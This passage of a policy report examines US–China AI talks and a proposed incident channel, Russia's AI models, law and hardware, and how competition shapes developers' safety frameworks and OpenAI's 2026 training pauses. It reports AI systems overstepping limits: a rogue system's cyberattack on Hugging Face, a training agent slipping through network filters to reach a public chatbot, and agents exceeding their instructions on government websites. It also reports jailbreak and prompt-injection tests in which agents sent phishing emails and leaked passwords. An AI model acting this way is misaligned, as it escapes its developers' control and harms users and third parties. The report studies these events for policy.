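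Neither government has defined an incident, and Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. A government could therefore stay silent about almost any accident without breaking the agreement. As late as 17 November, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

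The Chinese list also included a plan for the two countries' militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum would be separate from the AI channel, but a military crisis that began with an AI system might involve both.

### Shenzhen: two accounts of one meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The meeting lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Washington had tightened its chip rules again three days earlier.

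In Xinhua's readout, Xi addressed AI in one sentence, calling for more communication and coordination to guard against its safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump, in the same readout, listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The readout contains nothing about military decisions or guardrails.

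Both of those come from the American side. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant. This is closer to a shared opinion than to an agreement, because the guardrails are undefined and neither side can comply with or violate them.

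Bessent made a more specific claim the next day in a CNBC interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the understanding was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target would break a rule covering any military decision, but perhaps not one covering only major actions. It is also unclear whether a human would have to choose each target or could approve the whole operation in advance.

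The claim is plausible, since Xi often speaks of human control and both countries had already accepted the principle for nuclear weapons. But both governments included the Lima statement in their readouts, whereas Bessent is the only source for this understanding. China has also defined autonomous weapons very narrowly at the UN, so the two governments might agree on the wording and still disagree about which weapons it covers.

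#### The November exchange and Miami

Whether the exchange due in November took place depends partly on whether a conversation between the presidents counts. If it does, the exchange happened on 19 November. Yonhap thought the date in the White House text probably referred to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. On 10 November, Bessent said that meeting would "advance" the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

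There seems to be no public report of a separate round of AI talks between officials. China's commerce ministry announced that trade officials had met by video on 13 November, so the lack of a similar announcement about AI talks is weak evidence that none took place. The two sides could still have met without announcing it.

Trump and Xi are due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting this year. They still have to deal with tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Neither government has published an AI agenda for the meeting. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), so the wider summit is unlikely to produce rules on it.

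### What each side wants

Washington's aims have widened since May, when Bessent spoke mainly about non-state actors. By November he also wanted the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, and to prevent what he called "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He sees cooperation on accidents as compatible with competition. In the interview about military decisions, he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

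The administration firmly opposes international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, on the day he met Xi, Trump repeated his opposition to global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also endorsed minimum guardrails that day, so he may accept a few arrangements with China that he would refuse from an international body.

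China wants to be treated as an equal. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incidents and testing methods, but says China would not accept "being folded passively into" standards that the United States sets alone. She also fears that the United States could use safety as a reason to restrict ordinary AI, open models and scientific exchange. China has repeatedly asked for the central role to go to the UN, where it has more support than the United States does.

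Chinese concern about AI appears in texts for a domestic audience as well as in Xi's calls for human control, which could be mere diplomacy. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

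Party officials read Qiushi for guidance, so the essay is better evidence of official concern than a speech to foreigners would be. However, it does not commit the government to anything, and its warning about shared danger also supports China's campaign for global rules.

### The case for doubt

Sceptics can point to earlier hotlines that failed when the two countries needed them. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The presidents had had a direct line since 1998, but the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official. In August 2022 China suspended several military channels to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. The following February, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his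 American counterpart.

In these cases the telephones worked, but Chinese officials either lacked the authority to answer or chose not to, as a protest. A new channel would not change that, and a serious AI incident is most dangerous during such a dispute.

The 2015 cyber agreement is a reason for caution about promises between the two governments. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies, and they set up regular talks and a hotline. Chinese hacking of American companies did fall, but the security company FireEye found that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. American criminal charges against Chinese officers and Xi's reorganisation of his armed forces may have mattered more than the agreement. By late 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China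 had broken its promise.

That agreement was clearer than anything the two countries have agreed on AI, because it named the act it prohibited. But it had no inspectors, and each side relied on its own investigators to decide who was behind an attack. China denied the American accusations.

The two governments may also mean different things by "safety". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety from accidents and security against enemies. Siddiqui and colleagues found a similar mismatch in how the two countries test models for dangerous content. In talks on safety, negotiators could therefore spend months on censorship, hacking or chip supplies before they discussed the loss of control over a model.

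### Why an incident channel may still work

An incident channel requires much less of a government than the cyber agreement did, because neither side has to give up anything it wants to do. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Suppose an experimental American model escaped its developer's controls and broke into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and might have only hours to decide whether to retaliate. A quick American warning would give them another explanation and might help them stop the model. Washington would want the same warning if a Chinese model escaped.

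Some people compare the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which has a better record than the Chinese lines. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to help the ship. He had a strong reason to do so, because Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war, which could have led to war with the Soviet Union.

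A government has less reason to report an accident that it can hide. In 1986 the Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl disaster only after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention, to which the United States and China both belong, that requires countries to report nuclear accidents whose radiation could harm their neighbours. An AI agreement could similarly require a report when, for example, a model reaches computers in the other country, but that rule would miss a dangerous escape that a company contained in its own laboratory.

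Reporting also has drawbacks. A warning reveals that a developer lost control of a model, and possibly what an unreleased model can do. The government that receives it cannot be sure the incident was an accident, since an attacker could use the same excuse. Even so, that government could compare the warning with activity on its own networks, and it would know more than if no one had called.

### From a channel to a binding commitment

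So far the two governments have agreed only on steps that do not restrict what their developers build. Neither is known to have proposed a limit in these talks, so it is unclear whether they would reject one. But the United States kept chip controls out of the September discussion, so the talks do not yet include the kind of trade that Stafford and Trager modelled, in which the leader gives a laggard something in return for restraint.

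Asia Society sees a more practical obstacle. In both countries, the people who know how to test frontier models have little power over them, while those in charge often lack the technical knowledge. The American testing centre, CAISI, depends on voluntary arrangements with companies and cannot block a model's release. In China, several ministries have a claim to oversee AI, but no body has clear authority to judge the most advanced models. Without bodies that have both expertise and authority, the two leaders could agree to a limit that nobody could define or apply.

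The briefing forecasts one to two years of work on technical exchanges and small agreements, probably beginning with cyber and biological misuse. Nuclear and biological dangers may be the easiest subjects to start with, because neither country wants terrorists to get such weapons. The US Department of Energy has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting since April 2024, and China's AI safety framework lists the same kind of misuse. Cyberattacks are a harder subject because American officials accuse China of carrying them out.

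But weak institutions may reflect a lack of political will. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its model evaluations. A government that wanted an agreement based on shared testing would have good reason to strengthen the centre.

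## Russia's position

The talks between the United States and China leave out Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and an army that already uses AI in combat. Russia has no frontier developer, so a limit on frontier training might work without its participation. Whether Russia could still undermine an agreement depends on what its companies can build, what hardware they can get and what its government wants from AI.

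### Russian models and their Chinese foundations

On 26 November 2026 the state-controlled bank Sber released GigaChat 4, the largest Russian language model. Antipov (2026) reports in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* that it has 708 billion parameters, about 41 billion of them active at a time, and that Sber aimed to train it on about 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The model is open-weight, and its licence allows commercial use.

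GigaChat 4 scored 71% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks through a computer's command line. China's DeepSeek 4.1 scored 62%, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 72%, and the French Mistral 4 Large scored 78%. On a set of very hard academic questions, GigaChat 4 scored 24% and DeepSeek scored 43%.

Sber ran these tests itself, and its results vary a lot with the set-up. Its July model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, reported that GigaChat 4's predecessor scored 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. In November Sber reported 64.7% for the same model. The higher score may come from a separate reasoning version or from better test software. Either way, the 22-point difference is larger than the 16 points by which GigaChat 4 supposedly improved on that model.

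Sber also chose favorable comparisons for GigaChat 4. The press release in ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026) compares it with DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen and Mistral, but with no American model. GigaChat 4 probably trails the leading American models by more than the best Chinese models do, though no independent test shows the size of the gap.

Training GigaChat 4 took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, according to a common rule of thumb that multiplies the active parameters by the number of tokens and then by six. 1,600 H100 chips could perform that many operations in three months at 40% of their top speed. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about a hundred times as much computation to train Grok 4 in 2025. Experts cited by the business newspaper Vedomosti put the cost of developing Sber's model at 4–6 billion roubles, or roughly $50–75 million.

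Apart from Sber, Russia's main AI developers build on Chinese models. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) traces YandexGPT 5 Pro, T-Bank's T-Pro and T-Lite, and the Cotype models of the telecoms group MTS to Alibaba's Qwen. Sber says it trains GigaChat from scratch, but its engineers modelled the design on DeepSeek's.

Russian businesses also use Chinese models directly. On Yandex's cloud platform, Qwen and DeepSeek together processed 35% of the tokens in the first half of 2026, while Yandex's own models processed 54%, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026).

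### Hardware, staff and the war

Nobody seems to have published a careful count of Russia's AI chips, so the nearest substitute is the electrical capacity of its data centres. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) puts the total at 1.2–1.7 gigawatts, compared with 1.3 gigawatts for a single xAI campus. Much of the Russian capacity runs ordinary websites and business software.

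CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that the government aims to increase domestic computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop by 2030. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, or the output of about 1,000 H100s at the precision common in AI training and about 15,000 at the higher precision of scientific supercomputers. Even 15,000 would be less than 1% of what China had at the end of 2025. The target may leave out private hardware, so it is a poor guide to what Sber and Yandex own.

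Western export controls keep Russia from buying the best chips openly. Russia's imports of graphics processors and other AI-related chips in 2024 were 84% below their level before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*. That figure misses some shipments through third countries. Kuteynikov and Popovets describe the hardware behind Russian models as a mixture of Chinese chips and Western ones that companies bought before the controls or smuggled in later. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes a Russian firm whose "sovereign" server design still depends on grey-market chips. Sber's instructions for running GigaChat 4 specify sixteen Nvidia H100s.

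In May 2026 Sber was looking for Chinese chips. China is itself short of chips, so any large sale to Russia would leave fewer for Chinese developers.

Russia has also lost many of the specialists who could make better use of its scarce hardware. The Carnegie Endowment blames the war, sanctions and the emigration of specialists for a widening technology gap. Nebius, one of the most successful companies with Russian roots, now operates from the Netherlands under Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh. Russia spent 0.94% of GDP on research and development in 2023, compared with 2.6% in China.

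The war also takes money, and defence accounted for about a third of the federal budget in 2025. It puts data centres at risk too. In April 2024 Ukrainian hackers claimed to have wiped OwenCloud, a Russian data centre that served arms and energy companies. Ukrainian drones have repeatedly hit energy sites deep inside Russia, and a large AI campus could be vulnerable because it would need a great deal of power at a single known location.

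Gateway House, an Indian foreign policy institute, takes a more favourable view of Russia's AI sector, pointing out that it should have collapsed after 2022 but did not. It values Russia's AI market at $6.3 billion in 2025. bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* puts domestic AI software at $318 million, so the larger figure must include much more than software. The same article reports that use of AI chips in Russian clouds grew sixfold in a year. Sanctions have evidently not stopped Russian companies from using AI, which takes far less hardware than training a frontier model.

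### A law about control

Putin signed Russia's first dedicated AI law on 26 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 September. It covers "large foundation models", general-purpose models with at least one billion parameters, including foreign ones available to users in Russia. That threshold is very low, since a model that small can run on a phone. The EU instead presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. GigaChat 4 would fall below the EU threshold by the estimate above.

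The law offers developers state support, and possibly protected markets, if their models qualify as "sovereign" or "national". To qualify for either status, the developer must be a Russian company, and the model must produce and store its answers in Russian-owned data centres in Russia and conform to Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A sovereign model must also stay under its developer's control throughout its life and be fully reproducible. A national model may contain foreign open-licence components, so models built on Qwen could qualify. The Atlantic Council says the detailed rules for both categories take effect in March 2027.

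None of these conditions concerns whether a model could escape its developer's control or help someone build a biological weapon. An earlier draft, published in March, dealt more broadly with individual rights and developers' duties. Lawyers and businesses criticised it as badly drafted, and by June a narrower bill had replaced it.

The planned values test could still be useful for safety. The digital ministry is drafting the procedure with the FSB (Russia's domestic security service) and the agency responsible for technical security. Under the proposal, developers would disclose a model's architecture and filters, and accredited laboratories would test its answers and try to get past its safeguards. The laboratories could use much the same methods to look for dangerous abilities if the government told them to. So far the government has been interested in political content. Meduza's *Ethics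 abroad, control at home* (2026) describes GigaChat and Yandex's Alice AI refusing to answer even innocent questions about Putin.

### The case for sovereign models

At Sber's AI Journey conference on the day of GigaChat 4's release, Putin said Russia must not end up in a position where someone "presses a button" and everything stops working. He warned that models trained on foreign values would quietly pass them on to millions of people. The state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports that he wanted Russia to set its own requirements for the safety and behaviour of its models, without excessive bans.

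Russia has good reason to worry that foreign suppliers could cut off its access to AI. In 2014, about 90% of its spending on IT infrastructure went to foreign vendors, according to estimates in The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. After the 2022 invasion, Microsoft and Oracle suspended their Russian operations. Chinese open-weight models are safer in this respect, since nobody can switch off a copy on a Russian server. But Russia would still depend on China for newer models and for chips.

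Putin once said that a monopoly in AI would make its owner "ruler of the world". At the conference he said that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority, and the Russian news outlet RBC pointed out the change. He added that the most advanced models keep getting more expensive and that banks could lose money on them. This position is sensible for a country that cannot afford to compete, though it may also be an excuse for losing. *Russia Says Its AI Lacks the Brains but Excels at Traditional Values*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that earlier in 2026 Putin ranked Russia among three countries able to build their own models for sensitive uses. The French company Mistral's lead on Terminal-Bench in Sber's own test suggests that France also belongs on the list.

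Sber is trying to sell this independence to other countries. Its first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, said in June that the bank was looking to sell in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. He admitted that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones, but said they would be cheaper and easier to adapt. Promotion abroad is one of the new law's aims.

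The Atlantic Council questions how much control a buyer would have, since the Russian state could reach foreign users' data if the model ran in Russia. GigaChat 4's open licence partly addresses this concern by letting a government run the model on its own servers. But Vedyakhin says foreign partners often lack the specialists to adapt GigaChat, so many would still depend on Sber for that work. A country with enough specialists could adapt DeepSeek or Qwen instead.

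### Autonomous weapons and diplomacy

Russia has voted against the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, and its diplomats argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that new binding rules would be premature. The war in Ukraine gives Russia a more practical reason to oppose such rules. A drone needs a radio link if a human must approve each strike, and both armies constantly jam those links. A drone that chooses its own target can keep working when its link is jammed.

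CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used such a weapon already. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2U drones found no parts for a link to an operator, but found a computer that could run target-recognition software. The drones also appeared to use visual markings to coordinate in groups. The evidence comes mostly from Ukraine, Russia's enemy, and does not establish how well the software distinguishes soldiers from civilians. CSIS reports that Russia kept developing the drone despite civilian casualties. This resembles the behavior of the hostile laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model, who deploys a technology before understanding it. However, one type of drone is weak evidence of how Russia would treat a far more powerful system.

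Russia's AI-equipped unmanned weapons need little computing power. CSIS identified 705 AI-related components in Russian unmanned systems and found that more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States. Most were ordinary commercial electronics. A limit on training frontier AI models would therefore barely affect these weapons.

Russia supports some international rules on AI at the UN and in BRICS, a group that also includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa. In July 2025 BRICS leaders called for AI governance centred on the UN and respect for national sovereignty. Russia also promotes its own code of AI ethics there. It gives up little by supporting such texts, because they do not limit its weapons, and a norm against withholding technology would help Russia because it is under sanctions. *The rise of AI sovereignty* (Asmolov, 2026) treats AI sovereignty as a way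 for authoritarian governments to influence global rules. Democracies such as France and India also want national control over AI, so the idea would probably have spread without Russia.

### Whether a US–China agreement needs Russia

Russia probably will not reach the training frontier for at least several years. It would need about a hundred times the compute used to train GigaChat 4 just to match the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model. If its compute doubled every six months, the rate Gan assumes in his model of a pause, that would take more than three years. Russia is unlikely to grow that fast without a large supplier, and the most plausible suppliers are companies under the control of the agreement's members or their allies.

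The best argument against leaving Russia out is that it could obtain a frontier model without training one. Russian intelligence has broken into American technology companies before, including Microsoft, where it read executives' emails in an attack disclosed in January 2024. Sixteen H100s would be enough to run a stolen model the size of GigaChat 4. A pause would not create this danger, and it might give developers time to improve their security. But existing models would remain valuable targets throughout the pause, and Russia would have no duty to keep a stolen model's safeguards. Russian hackers could also use such a model for attacks that Washington and Beijing might blame on each other.

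Russia's open-weight models are a smaller problem today, because GigaChat 4 adds little to what anyone can download from China. That would change if China agreed to stop its companies from releasing their strongest models. Sber could then keep improving GigaChat, or Yandex could retrain the last Qwen release, and either could publish the result because the restrictions on Chinese developers would not apply to them.

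Russia could also host chips that China or an American company wanted to hide. About 100,000 H100s could train a model on Grok 4's scale in five months. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 140 megawatts, roughly a tenth of the capacity of all Russian data centres, so a project of that size would be hard to conceal from anyone watching Russia's power grid. There is no public evidence of such an arrangement, and China would have to trust Russia with the hardware and the secret. An agreement could reduce the risk, even if Russia did not sign it, by counting the chips that members send abroad.

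Russia's absence would matter most for rules on military use. American commanders would resist limits on autonomous weapons while Russia was free to use them, just as Russia's neighbours gave up their ban on landmines. China might resist less, since it is on better terms with Moscow. The United States and China could start limiting frontier training without Russia, and agree that China would keep selling chips to Russia only if the buyers kept to the same limit.

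## Competition and developers' safety promises

A limit on frontier training would bind American and Chinese companies, which today mostly follow safety limits they wrote themselves. If rivalry erodes safety, we would expect companies to weaken those promises when rivals get close and to cite the rivals as a reason. Several have done so since 2024. But in 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training its best models, at some cost, while its competitors carried on.

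### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. A framework names dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a developer must have ready before a model gains those abilities. Under Anthropic's original version, quoted in PC Gamer, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

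Later frameworks gave developers more freedom to respond to a careless competitor:

| Framework | What the developer may do if a competitor is less careful |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly, and in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
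| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Make its own use of the framework depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lower its safeguards against one type of danger, under set conditions |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Go ahead with a highly capable model, unless it has a clear lead or all its competitors have strong safeguards |

Google DeepMind argued that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer uses them. OpenAI reasoned similarly that its model's refusal to help a terrorist prevents less harm if the terrorist can already get help from an unprotected model. Before OpenAI loosens its own safeguards, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires it to confirm that another developer has built or released a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must then announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall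 risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

These conditions prevent OpenAI from dropping its safeguards, but they let it weaken them until they are only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer. If several companies had the same clause, they could all do so. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any use of the clause, though it may soon have grounds to use it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in the British tests of simulated cyberattacks, so the clause could apply if Kimi's safeguards are much weaker than OpenAI's.

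#### Anthropic's revision

In February 2026, Anthropic went further by separating the safeguards it would adopt regardless of its competitors from stricter ones that it recommended for the whole industry. It said it could not commit to the stricter ones on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one careful developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added that this had not happened yet. It also described its previous policy as applying whatever other developers did, but the 2024 version already had an exception for cases where competitors were careless.

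Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of its researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

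Anthropic has not promised to delay if it is in a close race with even one careless developer. Its policy does not limit "competitors" to American companies, so a single Chinese laboratory that kept its safeguards secret could release Anthropic from its promise. Armstrong and colleagues predicted similar behaviour, in which a developer can take only as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

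Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave three reasons for the change: tests of dangerous abilities had been too ambiguous to persuade others to act, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve the highest safeguards alone. On the last point, a report by the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The announcement did not name any rival country. According to Semafor, one executive put more weight on competition, telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reported that many outsiders saw the revision as a broken promise.

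Developers sometimes weaken their safety rules for reasons other than competition. Anthropic removed protection against skilled insiders from its stricter security standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied that standard. It argued that only a few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of users was the greater danger.

A foreign rival can also give developers a reason to strengthen safeguards. Anthropic recommends that developers protect their most capable models against the strongest attackers who are not part of a credible safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats. China's absence from an agreement could therefore lead American companies to tighten security even as it weakened their promises to delay.

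#### When promises become law

Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York and the European Union have related rules. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to meet the Californian and European requirements.

California's law makes it harder for developers to ignore their safety promises, but it does little to stop them from changing those promises, since a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification. Companies also have a reason to make looser promises, because they can be fined for breaking strict ones.

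### Audits and ratings

Twenty companies eventually signed the commitments made at the Seoul summit, and 12 of them had published frameworks by late 2025. Researchers led by Lily Stelling, several of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored those 12 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, measure and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them.

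The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified the capability at which they would stop development. These omissions are serious because such limits were the core of the companies' promises in Seoul.

These scores measure what companies wrote, but the companies' conduct is harder to audit. Stanford researchers tried to audit it for earlier promises that 16 companies made to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about half. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%. But the researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, so a company that guarded its models well without disclosing how would have scored badly.

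Some cases suggest that haste played a part. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine OpenAI's o3 model, compared with months for GPT-4, and that people familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish safety documentation until weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused it of breaking its Seoul promise, though Google said it was keeping its commitments.

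The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, asks independent experts to grade developers on their risk assessments, safety frameworks, disclosure and other practices. In December 2025 the grades were:

| Developer | Country | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C |
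| xAI | United States | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | D |
| Meta | United States | D |
| DeepSeek | China | D |
| Alibaba | China | D− |

The gap between the leading three developers and the rest is wider than any gap between the countries. xAI and Meta received the same grade as two Chinese developers, although they faced American law and had easier access to chips. The gap may exist because developers who are behind take less care, or simply because the leaders have more money and staff to spend on safety. Disclosure also raises a developer's grade, and the grades predate the revisions and pauses of 2026.

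### Chinese promises and tests

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed trade body. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models with simulated attacks, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on frontier risks. These promises resemble the Seoul commitments but leave out the most demanding one, to withhold a model whose risks are too high.

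According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published any for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, but anyone can check its count against what they have published.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the most detailed Chinese framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. It sets "yellow lines" as warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory then tested American and Chinese models and found none over a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical dangers. The framework does not bind DeepSeek, Moonshot or other companies.

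The Chinese government at least uses the language of competing on safety. Before the May 2026 summit, its ambassador in Washington called for a "race to the top" and for checking the brakes before setting off, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Anthropic uses the same phrase, "race to the top", for its own strategy.

#### American tests of Chinese models

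In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. It sent them plainly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to ignore its safety training. DeepSeek's R1-0528, which CAISI considered the company's most secure model, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also tested whether AI agents follow hostile instructions hidden in the material they work with, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as those built on the American models. In simulations, they sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away users' passwords.

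Moonshot's models seem to have similar weaknesses. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026, which found that Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction far more often than American frontier models. The later British and American tests of Kimi K3 measured how well it could attack computers, but not how often it refused to do so.

#### A rival government as tester

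CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls against China. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A tester with that interest could choose jailbreaks or comparison models that make Chinese products look bad, and a Chinese official has no reason to accept its results.

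But anyone can repeat the test, because DeepSeek publishes its models. In January 2025 Cisco, an American networking company, and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek R1 with an automated jailbreak on 50 harmful requests, and the model complied with all of them. In its own safety tests, published in Nature that September, DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate and found it considerably better with the company's filters added. Those filters do not cover copies that other people download and run.

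Cisco's comparison also weakens the case for blaming developers' nationality. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 complied with 96% of the 50 requests and OpenAI's GPT-4o with 86%, compared with 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o were therefore much closer to DeepSeek than to o1-preview. The sample was small, and the models differed in age and design. Still, Chinese models' poor results may be due as much to their developers' limited work on refusals as to rivalry with the United States.

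### OpenAI's pauses

In the summer of 2026 a rogue OpenAI system carried out the cyberattack on Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Then, on 7 August, it determined that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest danger level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework.

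On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. Its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. In the race models, safety slows a developer down, and OpenAI accepted both a delay and the continuing use of compute for monitoring.

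The framework appears to have contributed to the pause. It required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and Fortune (2026) linked the pause to that rule. But OpenAI wrote the safeguards and judged whether it met them, and some Astra training continued under the stricter controls. Customers were using Astra by 11 September, about five weeks after the Critical warning.

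#### The September incident

On 20 September, OpenAI was training an agent to search a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. The agent found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, less than a week after announcing the wider pause, and now trains frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

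OpenAI announced the wider pause hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. President Trump was unmoved, telling reporters, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In Armstrong's model, a large lead makes it easier to be careful, but Trump treated extra caution as a threat to the lead.

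#### How much the pauses prove

The pauses show that a company can slow down despite competition. OpenAI said the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to a 2026 report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”*. Its American competitors did not have to pause as well.

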